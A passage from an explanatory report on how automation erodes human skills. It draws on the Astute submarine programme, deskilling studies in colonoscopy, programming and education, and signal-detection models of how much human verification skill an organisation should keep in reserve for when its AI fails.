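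A firm that hires no beginners for five years will be short of the same experts whether it stopped hiring because of a recession or because of AI. The cause matters more for whether hiring recovers. It usually does after a recession, but may not if AI has permanently taken over the beginners' work.

### The gap before the Astute submarines

Britain's submarine industry lost skills through lack of practice before it built the Astute class. The cause was a gap in orders rather than automation. RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed the programme for the Ministry of Defence in *Learning from Experience* (2011). When the ministry signed the contract in March 1997, almost 20 years had passed since the previous class of nuclear submarines was designed. Employment at the Barrow shipyard had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. The yard had kept working on surface ships, but these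 are much simpler than nuclear submarines, and many suppliers of submarine parts had left the business.

The Barrow craftsmen had traditionally worked from drawings with little detail and relied on experience to fill in the rest, so the gap removed knowledge that wasn't in the drawings. When the new design software produced very detailed instructions, the workforce had to learn to follow them, which caused further confusion and delay.

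The ministry had also reduced its own ability to check the work. It gave responsibility for the design to a contractor that had never designed a submarine, and cut its staff at the yard from 50 to four. Construction began when very little of the design was complete, and nobody had a proper system for tracking progress. It did not become clear until August 2002 that the programme was more than three years late.

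Britain had to bring in the missing skills from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. From 2003 about 100 of its designers and managers helped with the design, and one of its employees eventually became the project's director at Barrow. By 2009 the estimated cost was £1.35 billion, or 53%, above the original contract price, and the first boat was 57 months late.

Lost skills explain only part of the overrun. The contract price was unrealistically low, the design software needed extensive changes, and the shipyard changed owners repeatedly. The National Audit Office (2009), which examines government spending, also reported that the ministry had slowed production of the next six boats to save money in the short term. That decision would add a net £400 million to their cost.

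RAND criticises the ministry for neither foreseeing the gap's effects nor budgeting to rebuild the skills, though it doesn't conclude that Britain should have avoided the gap at any price. Preserving skills is expensive too. The government later slowed the Astute programme again, partly to prevent another gap in production. According to the National Audit Office's *The Major Projects Report 2011* (2011), this added £200 million to the cost and delayed the boats by an average of 28 months. The National Audit Office's *The Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2018) still listed skills among the significant risks.

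An organisation can also pay directly to keep an ability. RAND's *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* estimated that one US Navy centre would need $30 million to $35 million a year to keep enough designers through a gap in design work. The money would pay for staff the remaining work did not require. An insurer could do the same on a much smaller scale, but it would have to justify paying people to stay good at work its agents already do.

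### Which skills can an organisation let go?

Organisations are right to abandon many skills. Few drivers of automatic cars need to change gear by hand, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that keeping up an obsolete skill takes time away from learning a useful one. Their case also gives some support to automation. For seven years the firm's tax reports were better than those its accountants had produced by hand, and after the crisis it tried to build some automation into the new system. The accounting manager was deeply frustrated by the withdrawal, but still told the researchers that margins were so thin that automation was "the way to go". On this evidence the firm was probably right to use the software, but wrong to remove it before finding out what it did.

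Human experts can also be single points of failure, like the accounting firm's key user or the insurer's employee who remembers the old garage rules. People resign, fall ill and forget, and software can preserve some of what they know. The Finnish accountants relearned their work partly from the records and manual of the old software that had eroded their skill.

An AI agent might preserve more if the insurer had it interview the employee about each of the garage rules and record which later decisions depended on them. Some of the employee's judgement will be hard to put into words. The insurer also has to store the record where staff can read it when the agents are down. Reading the record won't make anyone quick at the work, for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

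A firm can decide which skills to keep by asking who remains accountable for the result and how soon someone would need the skill unaided. An airline passenger doesn't need to know how to fly a plane, because the airline is accountable for the flight. A Finnish accountant can be held legally responsible for a client's tax report, and in extreme cases sent to prison, so they need to be able to judge the report even while the software is working.

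The answer to the second question has to be compared with how long it would take to get the skill back. If the work can wait longer than that, the firm can afford to let the skill go. For the insurer, with invented recovery times, the results might look like this:

| Skill | Who is accountable | When staff would need it | Time to get it back | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging emergency help | The insurer | Within two hours of a failure | Weeks | Keep |
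| Settling routine claims | The insurer | Within five working days of a failure | Months | Keep |
| Judging whether a rejection was fair | The insurer | Whenever a customer complains | Years | Keep |
| Typing paper forms into the database | The insurer | Within five working days of a failure | A day | Let go |
| Repairing the AI model | The supplier | Never | Not applicable | Leave to the supplier |

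Recovery time is the easiest figure to get wrong. The insurer may assume it can always hire experienced claims handlers, but other insurers may have made the same assumption and stopped training them. The accounting firm could at least call the people who had made its software, whereas Barrow had to bring in designers from another country.

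## What does the evidence say about skill loss?

The Finnish accountants described their lost skills from memory, and nobody had tested them before the software arrived. Several groups of researchers have since measured how well people work without AI after using it for a while. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the researchers asked different questions. Using AI may cause experts to lose skills or keep beginners from gaining them. People who have just lost access to AI may also try less hard for a while, even though they still know how to do the work.

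The insurer needs to know which of these is happening to its staff. A claims handler who has lost the habit of concentrating might recover within hours of an outage. One who has forgotten what a normal garage bill looks like may need months of practice, and a recruit who never knew has to learn it from scratch.

### Do experts lose skills they had?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines a patient's bowel with a camera on a flexible tube to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Some clinics now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the video.

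Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The AI was then active only on some days, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years' experience on average. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

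The clinics were much busier in the later period, which is one reason to doubt that the AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting each bowel. The later patients were also slightly younger, which lowers the expected number of adenomas, and more often men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences.

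The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the fall. Their detection rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest before the AI. This would be expected if some doctors had an unusually good three months and then returned to normal (regression to the mean). But most of the 19 did find fewer adenomas, and only four found more.

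With the AI switched on, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations, which is below their old unaided rate of 28.4%, though this difference could be chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which similar AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. If the Polish AI had helped that much, and only unaided skill had fallen, the rate with AI should have been well above 28.4%. Either the AI helped very little, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors looked less carefully whether the AI was on or off.

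The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about six per 100 examinations. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report that critics find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the steady number would also fit a loss that affected only the smaller growths.

A Norwegian trial then found no lasting change. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, whether or not it was an adenoma, so their percentages aren't comparable with the Polish ones:

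| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the less experienced doctors, the rise while the AI was on was statistically significant. The difference between the first and last periods almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctors had done the examinations. The experienced doctors' rates hardly changed.

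This is less reassuring than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with any change between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. A fall of six points, as in Poland, is just outside that range, but a fall of three or four points is well inside it. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better. Three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last period. They had also gained more than a year of practice since the first period, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

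The experienced Norwegians may have had little to lose, because they found no more polyps with the AI than without it. Some doctors in the trial found its sound signal disturbing. The measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it would not have shown whether doctors had become worse at spotting them.

Pedersen and colleagues point to another difference that could reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. It would be surprising if doctors with nearly 28 years' experience forgot how to recognise an adenoma within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without the AI, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less while the AI was on. If that is right, the Polish doctors had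 become less attentive, and their attention might have recovered soon after they stopped using AI.

An AI outage at the insurer would be more like the Polish situation than the Norwegian one. It would happen without warning, to staff who had used the agents the day before and expected to keep using them. The Norwegian averages cover months of work after the AI had gone, so a bad first week would barely affect them.

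A third colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for about three years and found that their unaided detection rates did not fall. An editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result "a reassuring signal". But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway, so the study can't show how good they would have become without AI.

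Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors, and research on them suggests that some skills fade faster than others. According to Margondai and colleagues, a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Their minds also wandered more. This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected manual skills to decline too.

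If the same pattern holds in offices, the insurer's staff will still know which screens to open when the agents stop, but they will be slower to notice that a bill for a new bumper doesn't match the photograph of a scratched door. A manager who watches them use the screens without trouble could easily conclude that their skills are fine.

### Do learners fail to gain the skill?

The evidence on learners is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI and then give everyone the same test. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin, two researchers at Anthropic, did this with 52 professional Python programmers. According to the blog Engineer's Codex, each had to complete a task using Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that was new to them. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, and the others had only web search and the library's documentation.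 All the programmers then took a quiz.

The AI group scored 17% lower, a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point scale. If the scores followed a bell curve, a typical programmer from the AI group would have ranked about 23rd from the bottom among 100 from the other group. The AI group didn't save much time; its median was about 19.5 minutes, compared with 23 for the other group, and that difference could be due to chance. With only 26 people in each group, the true loss of learning could be much smaller or larger.

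The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults in code), a skill programmers need to check what an AI has written. The insurer should therefore be careful about training new engineers by having them supervise the agent that maintains its claims software.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of this research, reports that Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens. Programmers who stayed engaged with the problem tended to learn, and those who handed it to the assistant tended not to. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the keener ones might have learned more with any tool.

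An experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Fan also describes, avoids this problem by assigning the kind of help at random. About 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or with no AI. Students using ordinary GPT-4 scored 48% higher on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% lower in a later unaided exam. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127%, but exam scores did not differ detectably from those of students without AI, so the practice scores were a poor guide to what students had learned.

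Losses can last for weeks. In Barcaui's study of 120 people, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied without one. AI can also teach if its designers set it up to. *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where some pupils used the educational website Khan Academy with an AI tutor that coached them without giving answers. Over a school year, their mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more than those of other pupils, enough to move an average pupil up about three places in a group of 100.

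AI may help learners most when it marks their work. Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise communicating with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts and guided them. According to Fan, they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the qualities measured, enough to move an average person to about the 84th percentile. The insurer could train recruits similarly by having them settle routine claims themselves, with an agent commenting afterwards. Managers would have to accept that this takes longer than letting the agent do the work.

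### Do people try less once the help is gone?

Someone who performs badly in the first minutes without AI may not have lost any skill. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked at this in three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 problems with fractions. Some had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions, so they could get an answer by typing one word. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone.

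People who had lost the assistant solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while those who never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%. The higher skip rate suggests that they did worse partly because they lost patience, since someone who still wants to solve a problem will at least try an answer.

The first experiment had a flaw that exaggerated the gap. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to leave out people who couldn't do fractions. But people with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak participants remained in the AI group.

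The researchers fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with the AI group solving 71% of the problems and the other group 77%, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a larger gap of 76% against 89%. The effect is therefore probably real, but for fractions the second experiment gives a much better estimate of its size than the first.

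Participants in Liu and colleagues' study earned the same whether they answered correctly or not, and there was no penalty for skipping questions. Claims handlers have more reason to keep trying, because customers are waiting and the firm is answerable for mistakes. The researchers also tested participants only in the first minutes after removing the AI, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

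Other experiments found no harm, or even a benefit. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it in a supervised room, with or without AI. When the students then took tests without help, those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. A smaller gain remained a week later. It persisted among students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them.

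These students may have learned more, and Shen and Tamkin's programmers less, because the AI took over different kinds of work. The students spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, and the tests covered the topic they had been reading about. The quality of their essays hardly changed. The programmers used AI to write and fix code, which was the practice they needed for the quiz. AI seems to harm a skill least when it takes over work that doesn't exercise that skill.

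In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to office work. They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss about a problem in a business such as a café. Participants had to study a short report, explain the cause and propose a solution. Some had an AI assistant, which greatly improved their answers. Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI, and good answers earned them more money.

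People who had used the assistant did no worse on these questions. Those with less education scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than similar people who had worked without AI. Among the more educated, the gain was 0.071, which could be chance. But the questions were about a case the participants had just finished, so they could have repeated the assistant's explanation from memory. Cruces and colleagues therefore say that gains "carry over" and avoid calling this learning. An employee at the insurer might be able to explain why an agent rejected yesterday's claim but be unable to judge a new one.

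Among participants who relied heavily on the assistant, those who spent a long time on the task and those who spent a short time submitted equally good work, so a manager who saw only that work couldn't have told the two groups apart. Once the assistant was gone, those who had spent longer scored 0.67 standard deviations higher.

### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

The simplest way for a firm to look for skill loss would be to compare employees who use AI a lot with those who don't. The result could be badly wrong, because people who need help are more likely to ask for it. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims handlers, and AI has no effect on their skill at all. Half of them are strong and settle 90% of test claims correctly without help, while the other half settle 70%. If 40 of the weaker handlers and 10 of the stronger ones choose to use AI, the two averages are:

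Users: (40 × 70% + 10 × 90%) ÷ 50 = 74%

Non-users: (10 × 70% + 40 × 90%) ÷ 50 = 86%

The users look 12 points worse, although the AI has not harmed their skills. The bias can also make users look better if the most curious employees try a new tool first.

In Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment, 12% of the people who had access to the assistant said they didn't use it, and they later solved 89% of the problems. The people who never had access solved 77%. Both groups had practised without AI, so the assistant can't explain the difference. People who turn down help are probably better at fractions, or more determined, than average.

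*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In the study, 124 people solved logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. Everyone worked alone at first and again at the end. In between, some could give up a small part of their score to have a simulated AI reveal the position of one object. The researchers randomly assigned people to have no AI, help with a smaller score deduction, or help with a larger one.

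The three randomly assigned groups ended up equally accurate, so having access to AI hadn't made people less accurate. People who had asked the AI for help later placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. But people weren't randomly assigned to ask for help, so this difference doesn't show that the AI made them worse.

Access to AI may still have made participants slower. At the end, the group with cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group with no AI. The comparison is fair because participants were randomly assigned, though each group had only about 40 people. For the insurer, losing speed could be as serious as losing accuracy, since its staff would face thousands of waiting claims during a long outage.

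Wu and colleagues also found that how often people asked for help was unrelated to how much they improved, after accounting for their initial ability. People who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked improved more. This agrees with the other researchers' findings about how people used AI, but it has the same weakness, because people chose how long to think. Of the experiments described here, only the one by Bastani and colleagues, which studied schoolchildren, both assigned the kind of help at random and measured how AI that simply gave the answers affected unaided performance.

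### From individuals to an organisation over years

None of these researchers followed a company's staff for several years and compared them with similar staff who had no AI. The attempts to track adults over time are small. For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months, with 21 to 36 people each time and no comparison group. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%, but participants could use ChatGPT on the test problems, so the study can't show what happened to their unaided skill.

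The largest body of data comes from students. Fan describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problem AI could solve. Their results fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones. Other things also changed in those years, so this doesn't prove that AI was the cause. Still, it shows how a large organisation's output could improve while its people's skills declined, and why nobody would notice the decline without testing them under supervision.

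A loss measured after 15 minutes doesn't show how much skill people would lose over a year. The effect might build up, or people might get used to switching between working with AI and without it. The evidence from earlier technologies is mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They also cite a study in which people who habitually used satellite navigation had a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a driver who follows spoken directions doesn't have to plan the route. Having agents settle whole claims seems closer to following directions.

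The colonoscopy studies may understate the insurer's problem. The Polish and Norwegian doctors kept practising because they still carried out every examination themselves, while the AI only highlighted areas on the screen. The insurer's staff no longer handle routine claims, so their situation is closer to that of the Finnish accountants.

Studies of individuals also leave out hiring and departures, so they can't show whether an organisation keeps a skill. The insurer could still settle claims by hand after most of its staff had got worse at it, if enough others stayed in practice.

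For planning, the insurer has better evidence about its recruits than about its veterans. Randomised experiments show that beginners can learn less when AI does the work they are supposed to be learning, and that the design of the AI can prevent at least some of the loss. The insurer can reasonably expect veterans to perform poorly on the first day after the agents stop, since Liu and colleagues' experiments and the Polish study both suggest this. Nobody has measured how much skill a claims handler loses in a year. Sánchez similarly concludes that the evidence on doctors doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. To get its own figure, the insurer would have to test its staff on a sample of claims without the agents, then test them again a year later.

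## How much human skill should an organisation keep in reserve?

Once a firm knows how fast its people lose their skills, it still has to decide how much skill to pay for. An organisation's reserve is what its available staff can do unaided when its automation fails. The insurer can maintain a reserve by having staff settle some claims that the agents would settle faster, or by sending staff on courses. Either way, it pays now to prepare for a failure that may be years away.

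*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how much human skill an organisation should keep in reserve. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In their model, an organisation has to find a particular kind of error, such as a claim it shouldn't pay. An automated checker finds most of the errors, and trained people examine the same work and find some of the ones it misses. Occasionally the checker stops working for a while, and people have to find the errors without it.

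People lose 15% of their skill each period unless the organisation replaces it by leaving them some routine work as practice or by training them separately. The managers foresee this and choose the mix of practice and training with the lowest expected cost, including the full harm from every missed error.

Gan and Gan solved the model for three organisations that differ only in how good their checker is. Each has a long spell with a working checker and then loses it:

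| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors found while it works | When it first fails | 1 period later | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Gan and Gan simulated these numbers using costs and rates they chose for illustration, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation. In the simulation, the organisation with the best checker misses almost no errors while the checker works. When it fails, the organisation's staff do little better than untrained people, who would find about 13% of the errors.

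The checker in the model is also down 20% of the time, and a typical failure lasts about eight periods. The insurer's AI model is down about 0.5% of the time. If the checker's downtime were that low, an organisation that minimised its expected cost would keep even less skill than the table suggests.

### Putting a number on skill

The share of errors that people find is a poor measure of their skill, because someone who rejected every claim would find them all. A good measure also has to count false alarms, which here are good claims that someone wrongly stops. Signal detection theory does this. As *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* explains, it assumes that people report a problem when their impression of a case is stronger than some threshold. If they lower the threshold, they catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. A number called d′ (pronounced "d prime")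 measures how well they can tell good cases from bad ones, wherever they set the threshold:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of errors found. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645. If the insurer's staff find half of the wrong claims while stopping 5% of the good ones, then:

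d′ = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645

To find 90% of the wrong claims with the same rate of false alarms, they would need:

d′ = 1.282 − (−1.645) ≈ 2.926

When two sources of evidence are independent, the squares of their d′ values add. For example, combining four equally good, independent checks doubles d′ and quadruples its square, just as averaging four independent measurements halves the random error. Gan and Gan therefore measure skill in units of d′ squared.

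In the organisation with the middle checker, people working alone have a d′ squared of 2.71. Untrained people would have 0.25, so trained skill accounts for the other 2.46. The checker adds 6.25, which brings the total to 8.96 and raises detection from 50% to 91.1%. To find 90% of errors without the checker, the staff would need a total of 8.56, of which 8.31 would be trained skill. That is 3.4 times their current trained skill, for less than twice the detection rate.

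The insurer could measure its staff's skill with claims whose correct outcome it already knows, some of them with planted errors. With 100 wrong and 100 good claims, the standard error of d′ squared is about 0.8 for staff like these. That is small enough to distinguish 2.71 from 8.56 easily, but too large to detect the 0.37 that would be lost in a single period without practice. If staff find all 100 errors, z becomes infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual correction, which adds half a hit and one error to the counts, so 100 out of 100 becomes 100.5 out of 101, or 99.5%.

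Testing staff with the checker switched on shows how much they contribute in normal times. The middle checker alone would find 80% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the staff's skill should raise this to 91%. If staff who use the checker still find only 80%, they are probably accepting its results or finding only the errors it already finds.

### Why a better checker makes skill less valuable

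When a checker already finds nearly every error, a more skilled reviewer has very little left to find. Suppose the staff in the middle organisation gain one extra unit of skill. By Gan and Gan's formula, the benefit depends on which checker they have:

| Checker in use | Errors found now | With one more unit of skill | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 72.0% | 78.7% | About 7 |
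| Middle | 91.1% | 93.5% | About 2 |
| Best | 99.6% | 99.7% | About 0.1 |
| None | 50.0% | 61.1% | About 11 |

Extra human skill is worth most when there is no working checker. But the organisation has one most of the time, and with the best checker, extra skill adds almost nothing during those periods. The organisation therefore reduces skill until the benefit of the last unit again covers its cost. It cuts practice before training because, in the model, a small amount of training costs less than giving up the speed of automation.

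In symbols, let K be trained skill and G the checker's evidence, both in units of d′ squared. Let a be 1.645, the value that keeps false alarms at 5%. The chance of missing an error is:

m = Φ(a − √(0.25 + K + G))

The function Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a percentage. More skill or a better checker lowers m. The result depends on one further condition:

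∂²m ÷ ∂K∂G > 0

This means that as G rises, an extra unit of K lowers the chance of a miss by less. K and G appear in the formula only as a sum, so the condition is that evidence of any kind has diminishing returns.

Returns don't always diminish. If the organisation tolerates false alarms on fewer than about 2.3% of good cases, its threshold for flagging a case is so high that two weak hints may together push a case over it when neither would alone. Skill and the checker can then make each other more valuable, but only while together they find fewer than half of the errors. If the organisation would find at least half of the errors without trained staff, a better checker still reduces the reserve worth keeping.

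Some tools also need an expert to interpret them. A checker that flags a strange garage invoice without explaining why may help an experienced claims handler more than a new one. An insurer using such a checker would have a reason to keep more human skill in reserve as the checker improved.

### Retraining after the failure

In the simulation, the organisation with the best checker recovers quickly because it starts retraining immediately and the training takes effect in the next period. If training took four periods, detection would stay at or below about 21% until the fifth period.

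Gan and Gan illustrate the delay with a separate example, in which people lose 10% of their skill each period and training that starts when the checker fails first counts four periods later. Suppose the organisation needs a skill of 1 throughout. If it starts with exactly 1, it has 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 in the next three periods, which is too little. To have 1 left in the last period before help arrives, it must start with:

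1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

If training took 12 periods to take effect, the organisation would need to start with about 3.2. With a four-period delay, staff who must always find at least 50% of errors need to be able to find about 60% at the start. If the minimum is 90%, they need to start at about 96%.

The reserve can be smaller if recruits in training will finish soon, or if doing the work by hand restores people's skill. The Finnish accountants relearned their work on the job, although it took about two years. The extra reserve is also unnecessary for a short failure. Nobody's skill fades noticeably during a three-hour outage, so the insurer has whatever skill its staff have that morning. The delay matters when a supplier withdraws a product or a government order cuts off a model for months.

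When failures are long, a firm's incentive to train people is also strongest after the failure has begun, which is too late. Gan and Gan compared two patterns in which the middle checker is down 20% of the time. If failures are independent from one period to the next, the first unit of skill is worth 2.46 in the model's units of cost, whether or not the checker is working. If failures come in long spells, it is worth only 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. A firm can therefore need quite different reserves for two suppliers with the same average uptime.

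### Lowest average cost or a guaranteed minimum

On average, the organisation with the best checker misses fewer errors than the one with the weakest checker, at 8.8% compared with 15.0% over a long simulated history. It misses many more during failures, 41.3% compared with 23.0%, but its better performance in normal times more than makes up for this.

An organisation might instead want a guarantee, for example that its people could find at least 50% of errors whenever the checker failed. Gan and Gan calculated the price of this guarantee for organisations that all start with the same skill:

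| Checker | Lowest average cost per period | Added cost of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 1.835 | 0 |
| Middle | 1.203 | 0 |
| Best | 0.701 | 0.106 |

The guarantee adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because the cheapest policy already keeps enough skill. With the best checker it adds about 15%, but the total of 0.807 is still a third below the cost with the middle checker. In this example, the organisation therefore does better to buy the best checker and spend some of the savings on practice than to buy a worse one to preserve people's skills. A 90% guarantee would cost more, but Gan and Gan don't say how much.

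A firm needs a guarantee if good months can't make up for a bad one, as when a hospital gives a patient the wrong dose. An insurer that overpays some garages during an outage can make up the loss in better months. With a guarantee, a firm also doesn't have to estimate how often a rare failure will happen, which it can seldom learn from its own history.

A firm that doesn't bear all the harm from its errors will keep less skill than this. In the simulation, an organisation with the middle checker that bears only 30% of the harm keeps a skill level of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and finds 23% of errors when the checker fails. The insurer is partly in this position, because most of the loss from a wrongly rejected claim falls on the customer. A regulator might therefore want to require a minimum level of skill even if the insurer's managers have calculated correctly.

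### Accepting more false alarms

During a failure, people can find more errors without any extra skill if they stop more cases. In the simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases initial detection from 50.0% to 78.9% in the middle organisation and from 21.5% to 50.6% in the one with the best checker. The skill needed for a given minimum falls accordingly:

| Errors the organisation must find | Skill needed at 5% false alarms | Skill needed at 20% false alarms |
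|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.46 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 8.31 | 4.26 |
| 99% | 15.5 | 9.8 |

Suppose the insurer receives 400 claims a day and 2% of them are wrong. The checker is down, and the insurer's staff are as skilled as the middle organisation's. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they stop four of the eight wrong claims and about 20 good ones. At 20%, they stop six wrong claims and about 78 good ones, so they delay nearly 60 more customers to catch two more errors.

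*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* sets out signal detection theory's rule for choosing the threshold. People should stop more cases when errors are common or when missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm. By this rule, the insurer's staff should accept a false alarm rate of 5% if paying a wrong claim costs about 13 times as much as needlessly holding a good one, and 20% if it costs nearly 50 times as much.

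Holding claims does little harm at first because the insurer has five working days to pay routine ones. It does more harm in a long failure, when the held claims pile up and the same staff have to clear them. If false alarms often held up emergency claims, families would be left without a hotel room.

### If skill matters only when the AI fails

Gan and Gan's main result holds only when people and the checker examine the same work. Many firms will instead let AI do the routine work alone and call on people when it stops. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models this arrangement. In the model, a firm decides how much work to route through employees who are worse at it than the AI. Involving them lowers output now but builds skill for the next failure.

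Singh and colleagues distinguish an AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). If employees can't leave, greater capability has no effect on how much the firm invests in their skill, because that skill earns nothing while the AI is working. Greater reliability reduces the investment, since the firm will need the skill less often. In Gan and Gan's model, by contrast, a more accurate checker reduces the reserve even if it fails as often as before.

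The insurer's situation has elements of both. Its staff never see most routine claims, so for those, a more dependable supplier is a reason to cut practice but a more accurate model is not. Where staff review the agents' decisions, a more accurate model makes their skill less valuable in normal times.

Reliability also makes skill harder to maintain in this second model, because employees learn partly by taking over when the AI fails. The share of the work they must take part in to keep their skill steady is:

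h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

Here π is the chance that the AI fails, γ is how fast skill erodes and φ is how fast people learn. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, γ is 0.3 and φ is 0.5, and employees have to take part in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 98% if it fails 1% of the time. In another, skill erodes much more slowly and people learn faster (γ = 0.011, φ = 3.4), so employees have to take part in only 24% of the work at a 1% failure rate. A firm needs to measure both rates before it can use the formula to set a practice target.

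*Three Ceilings* (2026), which derives the same formula, concludes that a firm should either involve people just enough for their skill to grow or let the skill go entirely, because any less involvement eventually leads to the same decline as none. In that model people learn only from the AI's failures, but a real firm can plant errors or switch the AI off for some claims so that staff can learn without waiting for an outage. This makes a moderate reserve more practical than the formula suggests.

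Singh and colleagues show that firms tend to invest less in employees' skills when employees can leave and take those skills with them, unless employees care a lot about the skills a job builds. In that case, offering practice helps a firm attract them. A firm that only wants a fallback gives its weakest employees the most practice, because they cost the least to bring up to a useful level, while a firm competing for staff may favour those who are already nearly as good as the AI.

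In one example, two identical firms diverge, with one training its people fully and the other not at all. The firm that doesn't train earns slightly more per worker (7.732 compared with 7.465) because it later benefits from the skill the other firm built. The AI in this example fails 72% of the time at first, so the size of the gap means little for today's firms. But the insurer could reasonably worry that its competitors will benefit from the claims handlers it trains.

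### Testing the assumptions

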